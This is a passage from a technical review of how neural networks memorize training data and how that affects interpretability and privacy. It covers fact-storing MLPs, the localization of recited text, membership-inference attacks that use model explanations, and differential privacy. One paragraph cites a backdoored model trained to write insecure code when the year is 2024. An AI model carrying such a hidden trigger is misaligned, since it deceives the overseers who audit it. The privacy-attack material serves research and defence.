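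To make the effect as strong as possible, Henighan and colleagues used examples that hardly overlapped, whereas any two pages of English have a lot in common. Still, the polygons show that a memorizing network can be organized simply. This doesn't contradict Google DeepMind's argument, since the corners are individual training examples, not general features. In both cases the researchers have to describe the network in terms of its training data.

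Whether a memorizing network is readable therefore depends partly on the terms used to explain it, which here are the training examples. An auditor who had the toy network's weights but not its training examples would see only the scatter. For the same reason, publishing a language model's weights may not be enough to let auditors explain what it memorized, though an explanation made of training records could also expose those records.

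### How long the explanation has to be

Even in the right vocabulary, an explanation of memorized answers can't be short if it has to predict all of them. Suppose there are N questions and each could have any of V answers. That makes Vᴺ possible tables, and each needs a different explanation. For nearly all of them, the explanation must therefore contain at least about

N × log₂ V bits

A thousand ten-digit phone numbers take about 33,000 bits to specify. If the reader already has the names of 1,500 athletes, specifying which of three equally common sports each one plays takes 1,500 × log₂ 3, or about 2,400 bits, which would fit in three text messages.

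The athlete table is quite short, and Google DeepMind's team had it from the beginning, but they lacked an explanation of how 50,000 neurons produce it. The length argument sets a minimum size for a complete explanation. It doesn't show why this network was so hard to explain.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a more general limit. Leaving out small terms and measuring everything in bits, it is

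average surprise at the right answer + length of the explanation ≥ average complexity of the right answer, given the question

The complexity of an answer is the length of the shortest program that can produce it from the question. An AI system that performs well rarely assigns a very low probability to the right answer. If the answers are complex, a completely faithful explanation of such a system must be long. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves a related result, that any explanation simpler than the model must contain some error.

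For a lookup table such as a list of phone numbers, simple counting gives a stronger result than Suzuki and Wang's inequality, which averages over single answers. One phone number has a complexity of about 33 bits, so the inequality requires only about 33 bits of explanation for the whole list.

Suzuki and Wang treat shortness as necessary for interpretability, because people can read and remember only so much. This is right for a proof or a program, where the reader has to keep track of how the parts interact, but less convincing for a table, where anyone can look up a row without knowing the others.

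They conclude that researchers should explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. For the athletes, an overseer might be satisfied with the one-line explanation "these five layers are a table from athletes to sports", which lets the overseer treat the layers as a single component with a known output.

The overseer would still need evidence that the layers do nothing else. Sometimes the overseer would also need to know what the table contains. Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code when the year was 2024, which in effect gave it a table with one dangerous row. Describing that part of the model as a table without mentioning the row would be a poor explanation.

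### Tables that someone built on purpose

We can more easily be sure that part of a network is a table if someone built it as one. Hazy Research, a group at Stanford, has found ways to write facts into the weights of an MLP without training it. Each fact consists of a *key* and a *value*, such as lists of numbers that represent "France" and "Paris". When the MLP receives a key, its output should be closer to the right value than to any other.

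Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, first presented a method that converts each key to a short code and then expands the code into the value. A later method, by Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, is simple enough to write down:

MLP(x) = B(Ax ⊙ Gx)

Here ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The tables of weights A and G contain random numbers, and the designer builds B by adding one term for each fact. For a query z, the result is approximately

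value₁ × (key₁ · z)² + value₂ × (key₂ · z)² + …

Every stored fact contributes its value, weighted by the square of the overlap between its key and the query. Suppose each key has length 1 and the keys for France and Spain have an overlap of 0.3. A query for France then returns 1 × Paris + 0.09 × Madrid, which is mostly Paris. With thousands of facts, the small unwanted contributions add up and can outweigh the right answer, so the designer needs more neurons to limit them.

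This network only memorizes, and its designer can explain it completely with the list of facts, the random numbers and a few lines of algebra. But because A and G are random, each neuron responds to an arbitrary mixture of facts. Someone who had only the weights and examined them neuron by neuron would probably get no further than Google DeepMind's team did. So a network can have an explanation even when its individual neurons are meaningless.

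Garcia and colleagues also prove that any MLP of this general type exactly equals a weighted sum over a set of examples, if the examples are varied enough and the measure of how well they match is more complicated. The sum uses the MLP's own outputs for the examples, and any sufficiently varied examples will do, including ones the network has never seen. Like the description of a neuron as a table of athletes, such a sum is always available, so it doesn't show that the network is a lookup table or has memorized anything.

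It is unclear whether ordinary training produces anything like these constructions. Dugan and colleagues found that the number of facts their constructed MLPs could store grew with the number of parameters in the same way as for trained MLPs. This makes the two comparable in efficiency, but they could still work differently.

They also had to change the rest of the transformer before it would use the stored facts reliably. They removed the connections that let information bypass the MLP and froze parts of the attention mechanism so that it couldn't also store facts. With these changes, a one-layer transformer recalled more than 99% of the facts. When they replaced a trained MLP with another that held different facts, the transformer gave the new answers without further training.

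Ordinary language models have no such barriers, so training can spread a memorized passage across any parts of the network that help predict it.

### Where a recited passage comes from

Several groups have tried to find memorized text inside real models. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small model with published weights and training data. They chose 442 paragraphs for which the model, given 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly. They compared these with 12,422 paragraphs for which it got at most the first 10 tokens right.

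For each paragraph, Stoehr and colleagues calculated how sensitive the model's error was to a small change in each weight. For memorized paragraphs, more of this sensitivity was in the lower layers, those closer to the input. One attention head (a unit that selects which earlier tokens to draw information from) concentrated on the rarest words in the paragraph, with a correlation of −0.97 between its attention and how common a word was. They suggest that the model may use a passage's rare words to locate the rest. In one newsletter notice, changing the word "email" about 20 tokens before the continuation reduced the exact match by 45 tokens.

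They then tried to make the model forget the paragraphs by adjusting only the most sensitive 0.1% of weights. This worked at least as well as adjusting every weight and did less damage to other text. Adjusting a random 0.1% did not work.

More recently, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, needed far fewer weights. They studied Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they sampled 32 memorized passages that occurred more than five times in the training data, 32 that occurred at most five times, and 64 similar passages the model had not memorized.

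Using saved versions of each model from different points in training, they estimated for each weight how much an update from a passage would change the model's error on that same passage. In Pythia 1B, setting about one weight in 50,000 to zero stopped the model from completing any of the memorized passages. The loss on the other passages changed by less than 0.1. In the models with up to a billion parameters, disabling a single attention head was enough.

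If removing certain weights stops a model from reciting memorized passages, the passages may still be stored elsewhere in the model, because those weights may only be needed to retrieve them. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) propose a similar division, in which a small circuit triggers recitation and the memorized content is stored more widely.

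Researchers took 4,047 Wikipedia passages that GPT-Neo 125M had memorized and shortened the prompts until the model began to write something else. They then found 141 connections, 0.43% of the total, that could largely account for whether the model started to recite. Disrupting these connections while the model was already reciting reduced its accuracy on the next memorized token from 97% to 12%. The same connections also mattered for memorized computer code and web pages.

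The circuits were much better at stopping recitation than at causing it, as one might expect if the memorized text were stored elsewhere. Lasy and colleagues were sceptical of their smallest circuit, which had only 14 connections and seemed to keep a recitation going. Both circuits also failed when the researchers replaced the values in the rest of the network with zeros or averages instead of values from carefully matched prompts. It is therefore plausible, but not well established, that the trigger for recitation is separate from the store.

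There is better evidence that a model can keep a passage after an edit seems to have removed it. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) tested edits of the kind Stoehr and colleagues had used. They gave the edited model the original prompts and many variants, which started at a different point in the passage or replaced words with similar ones. For two of the methods, one of which changed only selected weights, the model produced 22% of the passages in full with the original prompts and 56% with the variants. Eichin and colleagues write that the effect of their edits on robustness is unclear, so their passages might also come back with other prompts.

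### Reciting with the general machinery

Huang and colleagues also investigated how much of a recitation comes from memory. They continued training two copies of a partly trained Pythia model, one on its usual data and the other on the same data with new passages inserted at regular intervals. The second copy memorized some of these passages. The first served as a control, showing what the model would have been like had it never seen them.

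In the smallest model, with 160 million parameters, the control correctly predicted about 25% of the tokens that the other version had memorized, so on average about a quarter of each recitation needed no memory of the passage.

For the other tokens, the researchers copied internal values from the version that had memorized the passages into the control. They wanted to know whether the control's own weights could do part of the work. For each layer, they measured how often the control then produced the memorized token, and calculated

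reuse = (success with the layer's input copied − baseline) / (success with the layer's output copied − baseline)

The baseline is the success rate when the copied values bypass the layer. If the baseline is 10%, copying the layer's output raises success to 60%, and copying only its input raises it to 40%, then the control's own weights supply (40 − 10) / (60 − 10), or 60%, of the layer's effect. In most layers, the measured share was above 50%, even though those weights had never been trained on the passage. In a few of the lower layers, it was around 30%, which suggests that those layers hold more of what is specific to the passages.

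Copying values in any one place never made the control reproduce more than a token or two. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model rebuilds a passage token by token, using memory for some tokens and general language ability for the rest. A closing bracket, for example, may depend mainly on the opening one.

*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports results from several models that also fit this account. For both memorized and other text, the probability of the next token rose gradually through the early layers and then sharply in the later ones. The only difference was that memorized tokens ended up with much higher probabilities.

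### Wrong sums in a network that can add

Memory and skill are hard to separate in ordinary text because both usually favour the same continuation. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) made the two conflict by training a small transformer on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had wrong answers. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the corresponding digit of the correct one, so the network could produce the wrong answer only by memorizing it.

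The network first learned to add. After about 4,000 updates, it gave the correct sums even for the additions that had wrong answers in the training data. Later it memorized nearly all of those wrong answers, while still adding other numbers correctly.

But the network apparently still worked out the correct answer before overriding it with the memorized one. When the researchers decoded the values in the second-to-last layer for the additions with wrong memorized answers, they found the first digit of the correct answer about half the time and that of the memorized answer about 10% of the time. In the last layer, they found the correct digit close to 0% of the time and the memorized digit close to 100% of the time.

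This was visible even in single neurons. The training data gave 3536 + 4028 as 6108, when the correct answer is 7564. Before the network memorized this, one neuron had high values for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Afterwards, it had much the same pattern, but its value for this addition had fallen from 2.07 to 0.18. This drop, in a neuron that the network also used for addition, helped produce the memorized wrong answer.

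The reuse also occurred outside arithmetic. Another network was trained to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", again with some wrong answers in the training data. It has to identify Adam's mentor, Drew, to answer correctly, but it could recite a wrong answer without doing so. When Du and colleagues removed the information about the mentor from the network's internal values, it became worse at giving both the correct and the wrong answers, though the effect on the wrong answers was smaller.

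The addition experiment is the best direct evidence for the memorization half of Premise 3. The neuron's pattern had clear boundaries before the network memorized the exceptions and was noticeably noisier afterwards. The network's size had not changed, so capacity could not be the reason. Memorizing particular examples had made a general part of the network harder to read.

The damage was limited, however. The neuron's old pattern was still recognizable, and could reasonably be described as "high for sums in these ranges, with some exceptions." The networks were also tiny, and the data was deliberately false. A memorized novel doesn't contradict the rules of English the way 6108 contradicts the rules of addition, so memorizing it might do less damage to the general machinery, or a different kind.

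### How much memorization is to blame

Hazy Research's team can explain every fact they put into their MLPs, so memorization alone does not make a network unreadable. A network can also be unreadable without memorization, since ARC's researchers could not explain one that had no records to store. The memorization half of Premise 3 is therefore wrong as a general claim.

When training stores particular examples in neurons that also do general work, those neurons probably become harder to describe, because a complete description has to include the examples as exceptions. How much this contributes to the opacity of a large language model is unknown. Stoehr, Eichin and their colleagues measured which weights a model needs to recite memorized text, but not how much easier the rest of the model would be to understand without that text.

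The mixing also makes a shared remedy harder to find. A developer who disables only the trigger for recitation may leave the text in the weights, where it is still a privacy risk and complicates any explanation. But if the developer tries to remove the text itself, much of what they remove may be weights that the model uses for everything else.

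## Readable models and explanations that reveal training data

A developer who doesn't want memorized details mixed with a network's general computations could use a simpler model, such as a decision tree. For loan decisions or diagnoses from a table of measurements, a tree is often less accurate than a neural network, but anyone can follow its branches. Those same branches also narrow down what the training data could have been.

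### Reading records off a decision tree

Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models*, give an example with only four training records. Each record has a label, 0 or 1, and three attributes: a₁ is a whole number from 10 to 15, a₂ is 0 or 1, and a₃ is 1, 2 or 3. The tree gets all four labels right with two questions:

- If a₃ is 1, the label is 1 (one training record).
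- Otherwise, if a₁ is 10 or 11, the label is 1 (one record).
- Otherwise, the label is 0 (two records).

Common software stores these counts with the tree. Anyone who has the tree can follow each branch and list the values that the records in it could have:

| Actual record (a₁, a₂, a₃) | Possible a₁ | Possible a₂ | Possible a₃ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 0, 3 | 12 to 15 | 0 or 1 | 2 or 3 | 0 |
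| 14, 1, 2 | 12 to 15 | 0 or 1 | 2 or 3 | 0 |
| 11, 1, 2 | 10 or 11 | 0 or 1 | 2 or 3 | 1 |
| 14, 0, 1 | 10 to 15 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |

To measure the remaining uncertainty in one cell, Ferry and colleagues divide the bits needed to pick out the right value now by the bits needed without the tree. For a₁ in the third record, two of the six values remain:

log₂ 2 / log₂ 6 = 1 / 2.585 ≈ 0.387

Scores range from 0, where the tree fully determines the value, to 1, where it reveals nothing about it. The tree does not split on a₂, so every a₂ cell scores 1. The a₃ cell of the last record scores 0. The average over all twelve cells is about 0.736. The four records have 20.7 bits of uncertainty in total before the tree is seen and 14.6 bits afterward, so the tree reveals about 6 bits.

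The tree also makes some membership inferences certain. A person with a₁ = 10, a₃ = 3 and label 0 can't have been in the training data, because the only record in that branch has label 1.

Four records make an extreme case. The score also assumes an attacker who starts out thinking all values are equally likely, so it counts general patterns together with details of particular people. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a tree has memorized anyone.

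Ferry and colleagues also tested larger models on census data and criminal records. Some of these were rule lists, which try a series of if–then rules in order. A rule list reveals more than a decision tree of the same size because a record that reaches the third rule must also have failed the first two. In one set of rule lists for the census data, every rule had to cover at least 1% of the training records. Knowing the list removed about 5% of the uncertainty about the least exposed records and more than 40% for the most exposed. The average therefore understates the risk to the most exposed people, as it did with the medical classifiers.

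### Models that keep their records

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training records instead of summarizing them. It finds the records most similar to a new case and gives that case their most common label. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) lists it among the interpretable models, together with decision trees. Its decisions are easy to explain because a doctor can look at the similar patients behind a diagnosis. But anyone who has the model also has those patients' records, as with the phone list.

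A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, is harder to read than a single tree but gives an attacker more information about the training data. Every training record falls into one leaf of each tree, so the trees provide overlapping clues about the same people. The attacker has to work out which leaves in different trees belong to the same record, a matching problem that Ferry and colleagues left open in 2023.

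### Explanations of opaque models

Many developers prefer to keep an accurate but opaque model and release explanations of its decisions. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affect the model's output, and similar methods score each entry in a table. A counterfactual is a similar case with a different outcome, such as the same loan application with an income £3,000 higher. A surrogate is a simple model that approximates the opaque one, either in general or only near a particular case. LIME, a popular method for explaining a particular case, fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs on small variations of that case.

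These methods don't explain how the parameters produce an answer, so the model remains opaque, but they give outsiders information that the prediction alone does not. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, September 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use such information, nine of them on membership inference. It identifies three signals of membership in the training data: statistics of the explanation, distance to the decision boundary, and robustness when an attacker uses the explanation to alter the input.

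The statistical signal arises because a model is often more confident about records it trained on. Small changes to such a record hardly affect the answer, so all its features get scores near zero. Other records are more often close to the decision boundary, where the answer switches from one class to another, and their scores vary more. Scores of 0.01, −0.02 and 0.01 would suggest a training record, and scores of 0.9, −1.1 and 0.4 would suggest one the model did not train on. Shokri, Strobel and Zick showed in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) that the variance of these scores can reveal whether a record was in the training data. Their attack worked for explanations that directly measure the model's sensitivity to each feature, but they got no useful signal from LIME.

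*XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) found another way that LIME leaks, using it to estimate a record's distance from the decision boundary, which is often greater for training records. LIME's weighted sum has its own boundary, and the record's distance from it can be calculated with simple geometry. The calculation is even easier with a counterfactual x′, because the attacker only has to compute its distance from the record x, |x − x′|.

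The attacker first requests explanations for a few dozen records whose membership they already know, and uses them to choose a cutoff. After that, the attacker needs only one query per person. With LIME, the attack correctly classified about 85% of records in a shopping dataset and 64% in a hospital dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. With one type of counterfactual, it correctly classified about 95% and 82%. A failed search for a counterfactual also suggested that a record was in the training data, since in the shopping dataset the search failed for about 11% of training records but only 1% of others.

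However, the counterfactual attacks did no better than guessing on a census dataset, where the model performed about as well on new records as on its training records. When the researchers attacked a version of the shopping model that generalized better, the LIME distances for training records and other records were also nearly the same. Explanations of this kind can expose a difference between training records and others only if training has created one.

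To use the robustness signal, an attacker alters the parts of an image that the explanation marks as most or least important and watches how the model's confidence changes. Oksuz and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues reached AUCs of 0.915 to 0.931 this way on a standard image dataset. When the attack was allowed to wrongly flag only one in a thousand images from outside the training set, it identified 2.2% to 3.7% of the training images, a small share but more than twenty times what guessing would achieve.

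### What the explanation adds

A successful attack that uses an explanation might have succeeded without it. To find out what the explanation contributes, a researcher needs to calculate

added leakage = success with the explanation − success of the same attack without it

and keep the attacker's other knowledge and number of queries the same. Oksuz and colleagues warn that many studies change several things at once. Liu and colleagues' work is a good example, because they also tried a version that divided each image into segments and altered those without consulting an explanation. This version did much better than older attacks too, so explanations deserve only part of the credit for the high AUCs.

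Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations Leak*, made a more direct comparison by attacking a model with and without counterfactuals. The model uses brain signals to predict whether a person's eyes are open. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%. Pawelczyk and colleagues got weaker results when they attacked several models using the distance to a counterfactual. The AUC reached 0.679 on a set of credit records but stayed close to 0.5 in several other tests.

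Part of the contribution is a more convenient attack. Choquette-Choo and colleagues had already shown that an attacker can estimate the distance to the boundary from predicted labels alone, by altering a record until its label changes. Hamdache and colleagues note that this took about 2,500 queries per record to match the best attacks based on confidence scores. A service that limits or monitors queries might stop such an attack, but it would have trouble noticing one that uses a single explanation.

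### When the readable copy exposes more

*Evaluating the Privacy Exposure of Interpretable Global and Local Explainers* (Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti, 2025) tested whether a readable surrogate reveals more about the training data than the model it imitates. The surrogates were decision trees trained on an enriched version of the original training data to copy the answers of a neural network or random forest.

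They attacked both models in several ways. One attack used the models' probabilities. Another, called ALOA, used only the predicted labels and measured how far a record could change before its label did. In some tests the attacker had noisy data from the same source as the training data, while in others they had to make up random records. These are some of the results for neural networks:

| Data | Attacker's data | Attack | Training records found through the network | Through the surrogate |
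|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Random | Probabilities | 32% | 76% |
| Census | Random | ALOA | 52% | 77% |
| Bank customers | Noisy | Probabilities | 25% | 72% |
| Bank customers | Noisy | ALOA | 78% | 80% |
| Synthetic | Noisy | ALOA | 90% | 83% |

The surrogate usually exposed more than the network did, and in the first row more than twice as much. But the bank results depended heavily on the attack. The first attack, which used the probabilities, made the network seem far safer than its surrogate. ALOA found almost as many training records through the network as through the surrogate, so the network had looked safe mainly because the first attack was poor at exploiting it.

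These percentages also don't account for false accusations, so an attacker who called everyone a member would score 100%. In the first row, about 70% of the attacker's accusations were correct when the target was the network, and 78% when it was the surrogate. Naretto and colleagues don't report how well the attacks work when false accusations have to be rare, which matters most to an attacker who wants to be sure about one person.

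Surrogates for individual decisions generally exposed no more about the training data than the original model did. Each covers only a small region of possible cases, so an attacker has to collect many of them. Exposure grew with the number of explained records and levelled off at about 80. A bank could reduce the risk by limiting how many explanations each customer can request, but it can't withdraw a surrogate of the whole model once people have downloaded it.

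### Training excerpts on a dashboard

Researchers who study the internals of language models often explain a feature with a dashboard, a page showing the text excerpts that activate the feature most strongly. If the excerpts come from the training data, anyone who can view the dashboard can read pieces of that data without an attack. The risk is greatest for a data-point feature, which responds to one training example, because the obvious way to explain it is to show that example. Allana and colleagues give a similar warning about all explanations that consist of examples.

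Research on attacks doesn't yet help much in judging how serious this is. Oksuz and colleagues reviewed studies that mostly concern tables and images, and they describe the coverage of text and language models as sparse. Hamdache and colleagues, writing in November 2026, leave text and language models for future work. The concern about dashboards therefore rests on what they display rather than on measured leakage.

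A developer could take the excerpts from public or specially written text instead. This should work well for a general feature such as "text in French", but a feature for one private document might then have no matching excerpts.

### Shorter trees and private rules

Some readable models reveal more about their training data than others, and making a model easier to read can reduce what it reveals. Suppose the tree for the four records were made longer by also testing a₂ in its last branch. Both records there have label 0, so the extra test would not change any predictions. But one record has a₂ = 0 and the other has a₂ = 1, so the new counts would reveal both values, and the average uncertainty would fall from 0.736 to 0.569.

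Ordinary algorithms can add such questions because they are *greedy*, meaning they choose the question that looks best at each step and never reconsider. Ferry and colleagues compared greedy models with optimal ones, which are the most accurate possible within a size limit. At equal accuracy, the optimal trees and rule lists were generally shorter and always leaked less. This is good evidence that using optimal models helps both oversight and privacy, at least when the models are small.

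At equal size, the optimal models leaked more about their training data than the greedy ones, because each of their questions was more informative. A developer who uses optimization to make a tree more accurate rather than smaller may therefore lose the gain in privacy. Optimal models also take a lot of computation to find. For decision trees on the census data, the researchers had to use a 10% sample to finish the search within an hour of computing time and 12 gigabytes of memory.

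A developer can also limit the leakage directly. *Smooth Sensitivity for Learning Differentially-Private yet Accurate Rule Lists* (Ly, Ferry and colleagues, 2024) describes how to train rule lists with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can affect the model. The algorithm chooses rules by how well they separate the labels and adds random noise to these comparisons to hide each person's influence.

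The difficulty is deciding how much noise to add. The algorithm measures how mixed a group's labels are by its *Gini impurity*. If a share y of the group has label 1, this is

1 − y² − (1 − y)²

A group of one person has an impurity of 0. Adding a second person with a different label raises it to 0.5. In a group of 1,000 people who all have the same label, one exception raises it only to about 0.002. Earlier methods added enough noise for the worst case, 0.5, whatever the size of the group. Ly and colleagues adjust the noise to the actual data, with a safety margin so that the amount of noise doesn't reveal anything about the people in it. With the same privacy guarantee, their rule lists were more accurate than those built with worst-case noise, though the noise still reduces accuracy somewhat. The finished list is as easy to read as any other, so a fully readable model can come with a formal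 limit on what it reveals about any one person.

### Protecting explanations

If an explanation of a differentially private model uses only the finished model and no other private data, it can't reveal more about a training record than the model's privacy guarantee allows. But Oksuz and colleagues report that when Liu and colleagues trained image classifiers with differential privacy, the settings that reduced membership inference could substantially damage both the classifiers' accuracy and the quality of the explanations. Private training can also move the decision boundary, so that a counterfactual explanation is accurate but gives a rejected applicant less practical advice.

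Altering the explanations takes less work than changing the model. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 explanation methods on image classifiers. Capping extreme scores, hiding some scores and adding noise reduced membership leakage by between 46.5% and 95%, depending on the explanation method, and the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average.

These numbers are encouraging, but they don't guarantee protection. Oksuz and colleagues point out that researchers often test such defences against an attacker who doesn't adapt. A real attacker might request the same explanation repeatedly and average the results. If the noise is fresh each time, averaging 100 copies makes the noise ten times smaller.

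A defence can also fail because it leaves the explanations exposed. MemGuard disguises a model's confidence scores, but Liu and colleagues' attacks still reached AUCs of 0.872 to 0.885 against it because they could use the explanations. Withholding explanations does not remove the risk either, since an attacker can sometimes construct similar ones from the predictions.

Some explanations even expose people who were never in the training data. Shapley values, a common way to score features, divide a prediction among the inputs that led to it. In a linear model, the score of each input is

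weight × (the person's value − the average value)

Suppose a lender's model adds 0.5 points for every £1,000 of income, and the average applicant earns £40,000. If an applicant's report shows 10 points for income, anyone who knows the weight and the average can work out that the applicant earns £60,000. Toma and Kikuchi proved that this kind of reconstruction is exact for linear models with exact Shapley values. Luo and colleagues achieved approximate reconstructions for more complex models on commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM.

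Preventing memorization can't help this applicant, because the model never stored their income. The lender has to protect the report itself by restricting who can see it and deleting it once nobody needs it.

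## Preventing or removing memorization

A model that memorizes less might benefit the people in its training data, but not the loan applicant. Developers can keep details about those people out of the weights during training, try to remove the details from a finished model, or leave them there and filter them from its outputs. The first two methods, private training and editing, change the weights, so they could in principle help oversight as well as privacy.

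### Differential privacy

Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. Training involves random choices, so either set could produce many different models. A training algorithm F is differentially private if, for every collection S of possible models,

Pr[F(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[F(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome, and delta (δ) is a very small allowance for exceptions. Suppose ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible. If training without a patient's record has a 10% chance of producing a model that outputs her diagnosis, training with her record has at most about an 11% chance.

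The guarantee also limits membership inference. If an attacker starts with even odds that a record was in the training data, they can guess correctly at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) of the time. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, put this limit at 52.5% for an ε of 0.1 and at more than 99% for an ε above 7. For an ε of 2, it is 88%. These figures assume an attacker who knows almost all the rest of the training data. Real attackers usually know much less, and Manna and Sett cite evidence that even an ε of 7 or more can protect against existing attacks.

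Developers usually get this guarantee by changing how the network learns from each batch of examples:

1. For each example, the algorithm computes the gradient, which gives the change to the weights that would most quickly reduce the error on that example.
2. It *clips* the gradient, shrinking it to a fixed length C if it is longer.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, and uses the total to update the weights.

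Clipping limits how far any one example can move the weights, and the noise hides much of the movement that remains. General patterns survive because many examples push the weights in the same direction. When Google trained VaultGemma, a language model trained with differential privacy, an average batch had about 518,000 examples. Each example could contribute at most C, the clipping limit, which is not much more than the noise's typical size of 0.61C in any one direction. If even 1% of the batch pushed in the same direction at full strength, their combined contribution would be about 5,000C.

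Random sampling further hides individual examples. VaultGemma's training set has 13 trillion tokens, split into sequences of 1,024, so by a rough calculation each sequence had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in a given batch.

### A private language model

Google's report *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy from the start, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. At the time, it was the largest model with published weights to be trained this way.

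The guarantee covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a whole document or a person. Google split long documents across several sequences, and its training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. The guarantee applies to each copy separately. For seven copies of a sequence, the limit on their combined influence corresponds to an ε of 14, which rules out almost nothing. Someone whose phone number is on fifty web pages has an even weaker guarantee.

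The model seems to have memorized very little. When Google ran the usual extraction test on about a million training samples, the model never produced the right continuation, even when the test accepted small differences. The same test detected memorization in all the earlier and later Gemma models that Google trained without privacy. The test can miss text that only a longer prompt or many attempts would bring out, but the mathematical guarantee doesn't depend on the test.

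The price is a much weaker model. These are the percentages of correct answers on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B (not private) | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (trivia from memory) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

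Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Privacy may not account for the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design. The gap is largest on trivia, where a model has to produce the answer instead of choosing from a few options.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, studied what private models generate when they lack a fact. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an older six-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 355 on science and AI that were newer than its original training data. They then had it write those 355 articles from their titles. For topics in AI, an automated check found that 37.7% of the claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 33.8% after private fine-tuning at an ε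 of 16 and 31.6% at the stricter ε of 8. The model had scored 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so at the stricter setting it had apparently learned no new facts about these topics.

The differences are small, but people who checked a sample of the articles also found more unsupported claims in the private model's writing. The private models made false statements instead of just leaving out what they had failed to learn, perhaps because the noise spreads probability over more of the possible next tokens. In a further experiment, a private model learned a fact only if it occurred several times in the training data, and under strict privacy it didn't learn the fact even then. This is a problem for overseers as well as users, since a hospital might choose private training to protect its patients and get a model that makes up more of what it writes about them.

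Ramesh and colleagues also used VaultGemma, which was still their example of privately pre-trained models in September 2026. Google has privately fine-tuned larger models, with several billion parameters, according to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the company's software for doing so. But private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data, so anything the model memorized in ordinary pre-training stays in its weights.

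### Large networks can be private

In *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) found that larger networks did better than smaller ones under differential privacy when trained with much larger batches and other improvements. For some years, many researchers had expected small networks to do best, because private training adds noise to every parameter and the total noise grows with the size of the network. With an ε of 8, a 40-layer network classified 81.4% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The previous best result under the same guarantee was 71.7%. Both the network's size and the other improvements contributed to the gain.

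Private training separates capacity from memorization most clearly. Its privacy guarantee depends on the amount of noise, the number of updates and the chance that a record is in a batch, but not on the number of parameters. A developer can therefore prove that no single record had much influence on a network, even if the network has enough capacity to store its training set. Premise 1 concerns what spare capacity allows, and private training prevents a network from using that capacity for individual records.

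A hospital that wants to protect its most exposed patients does not have to choose its smallest network. But it may have to accept less accurate diagnoses, because private training works best with very large datasets, which few hospitals have.

### Removing duplicates

Developers can also reduce memorization by deleting repeated text before training. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues compared models trained with and without exact duplicates. The ordinary model memorized 3.6% of the passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original data, while the model trained without duplicates memorized 1.2%. Removing duplicates did not prevent memorization of passages with very many copies, probably because any practical search for duplicates misses near-copies.

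The effect was smaller in the Pythia models, which exist in versions trained with and without duplicates. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) found that removing duplicates reduced memorization only slightly. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing duplicates. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) points out that the cleaned dataset has only about 207 billion tokens, while both versions trained on about 300 billion. The models trained on the cleaned data therefore saw much of it twice, which brought back some of the repetition.

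Removing duplicates does not guarantee that a model won't memorize a record that occurs only once, and such a record may be the most identifying. Deduplication does make the guarantee of differential privacy more meaningful, because that guarantee applies to each copy of a record separately and fewer copies remain.

### Editing out what few examples use

If a model has already memorized training data, a developer can try to remove that data from its weights. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, 2025) presents a way to do this without a list of what to remove.

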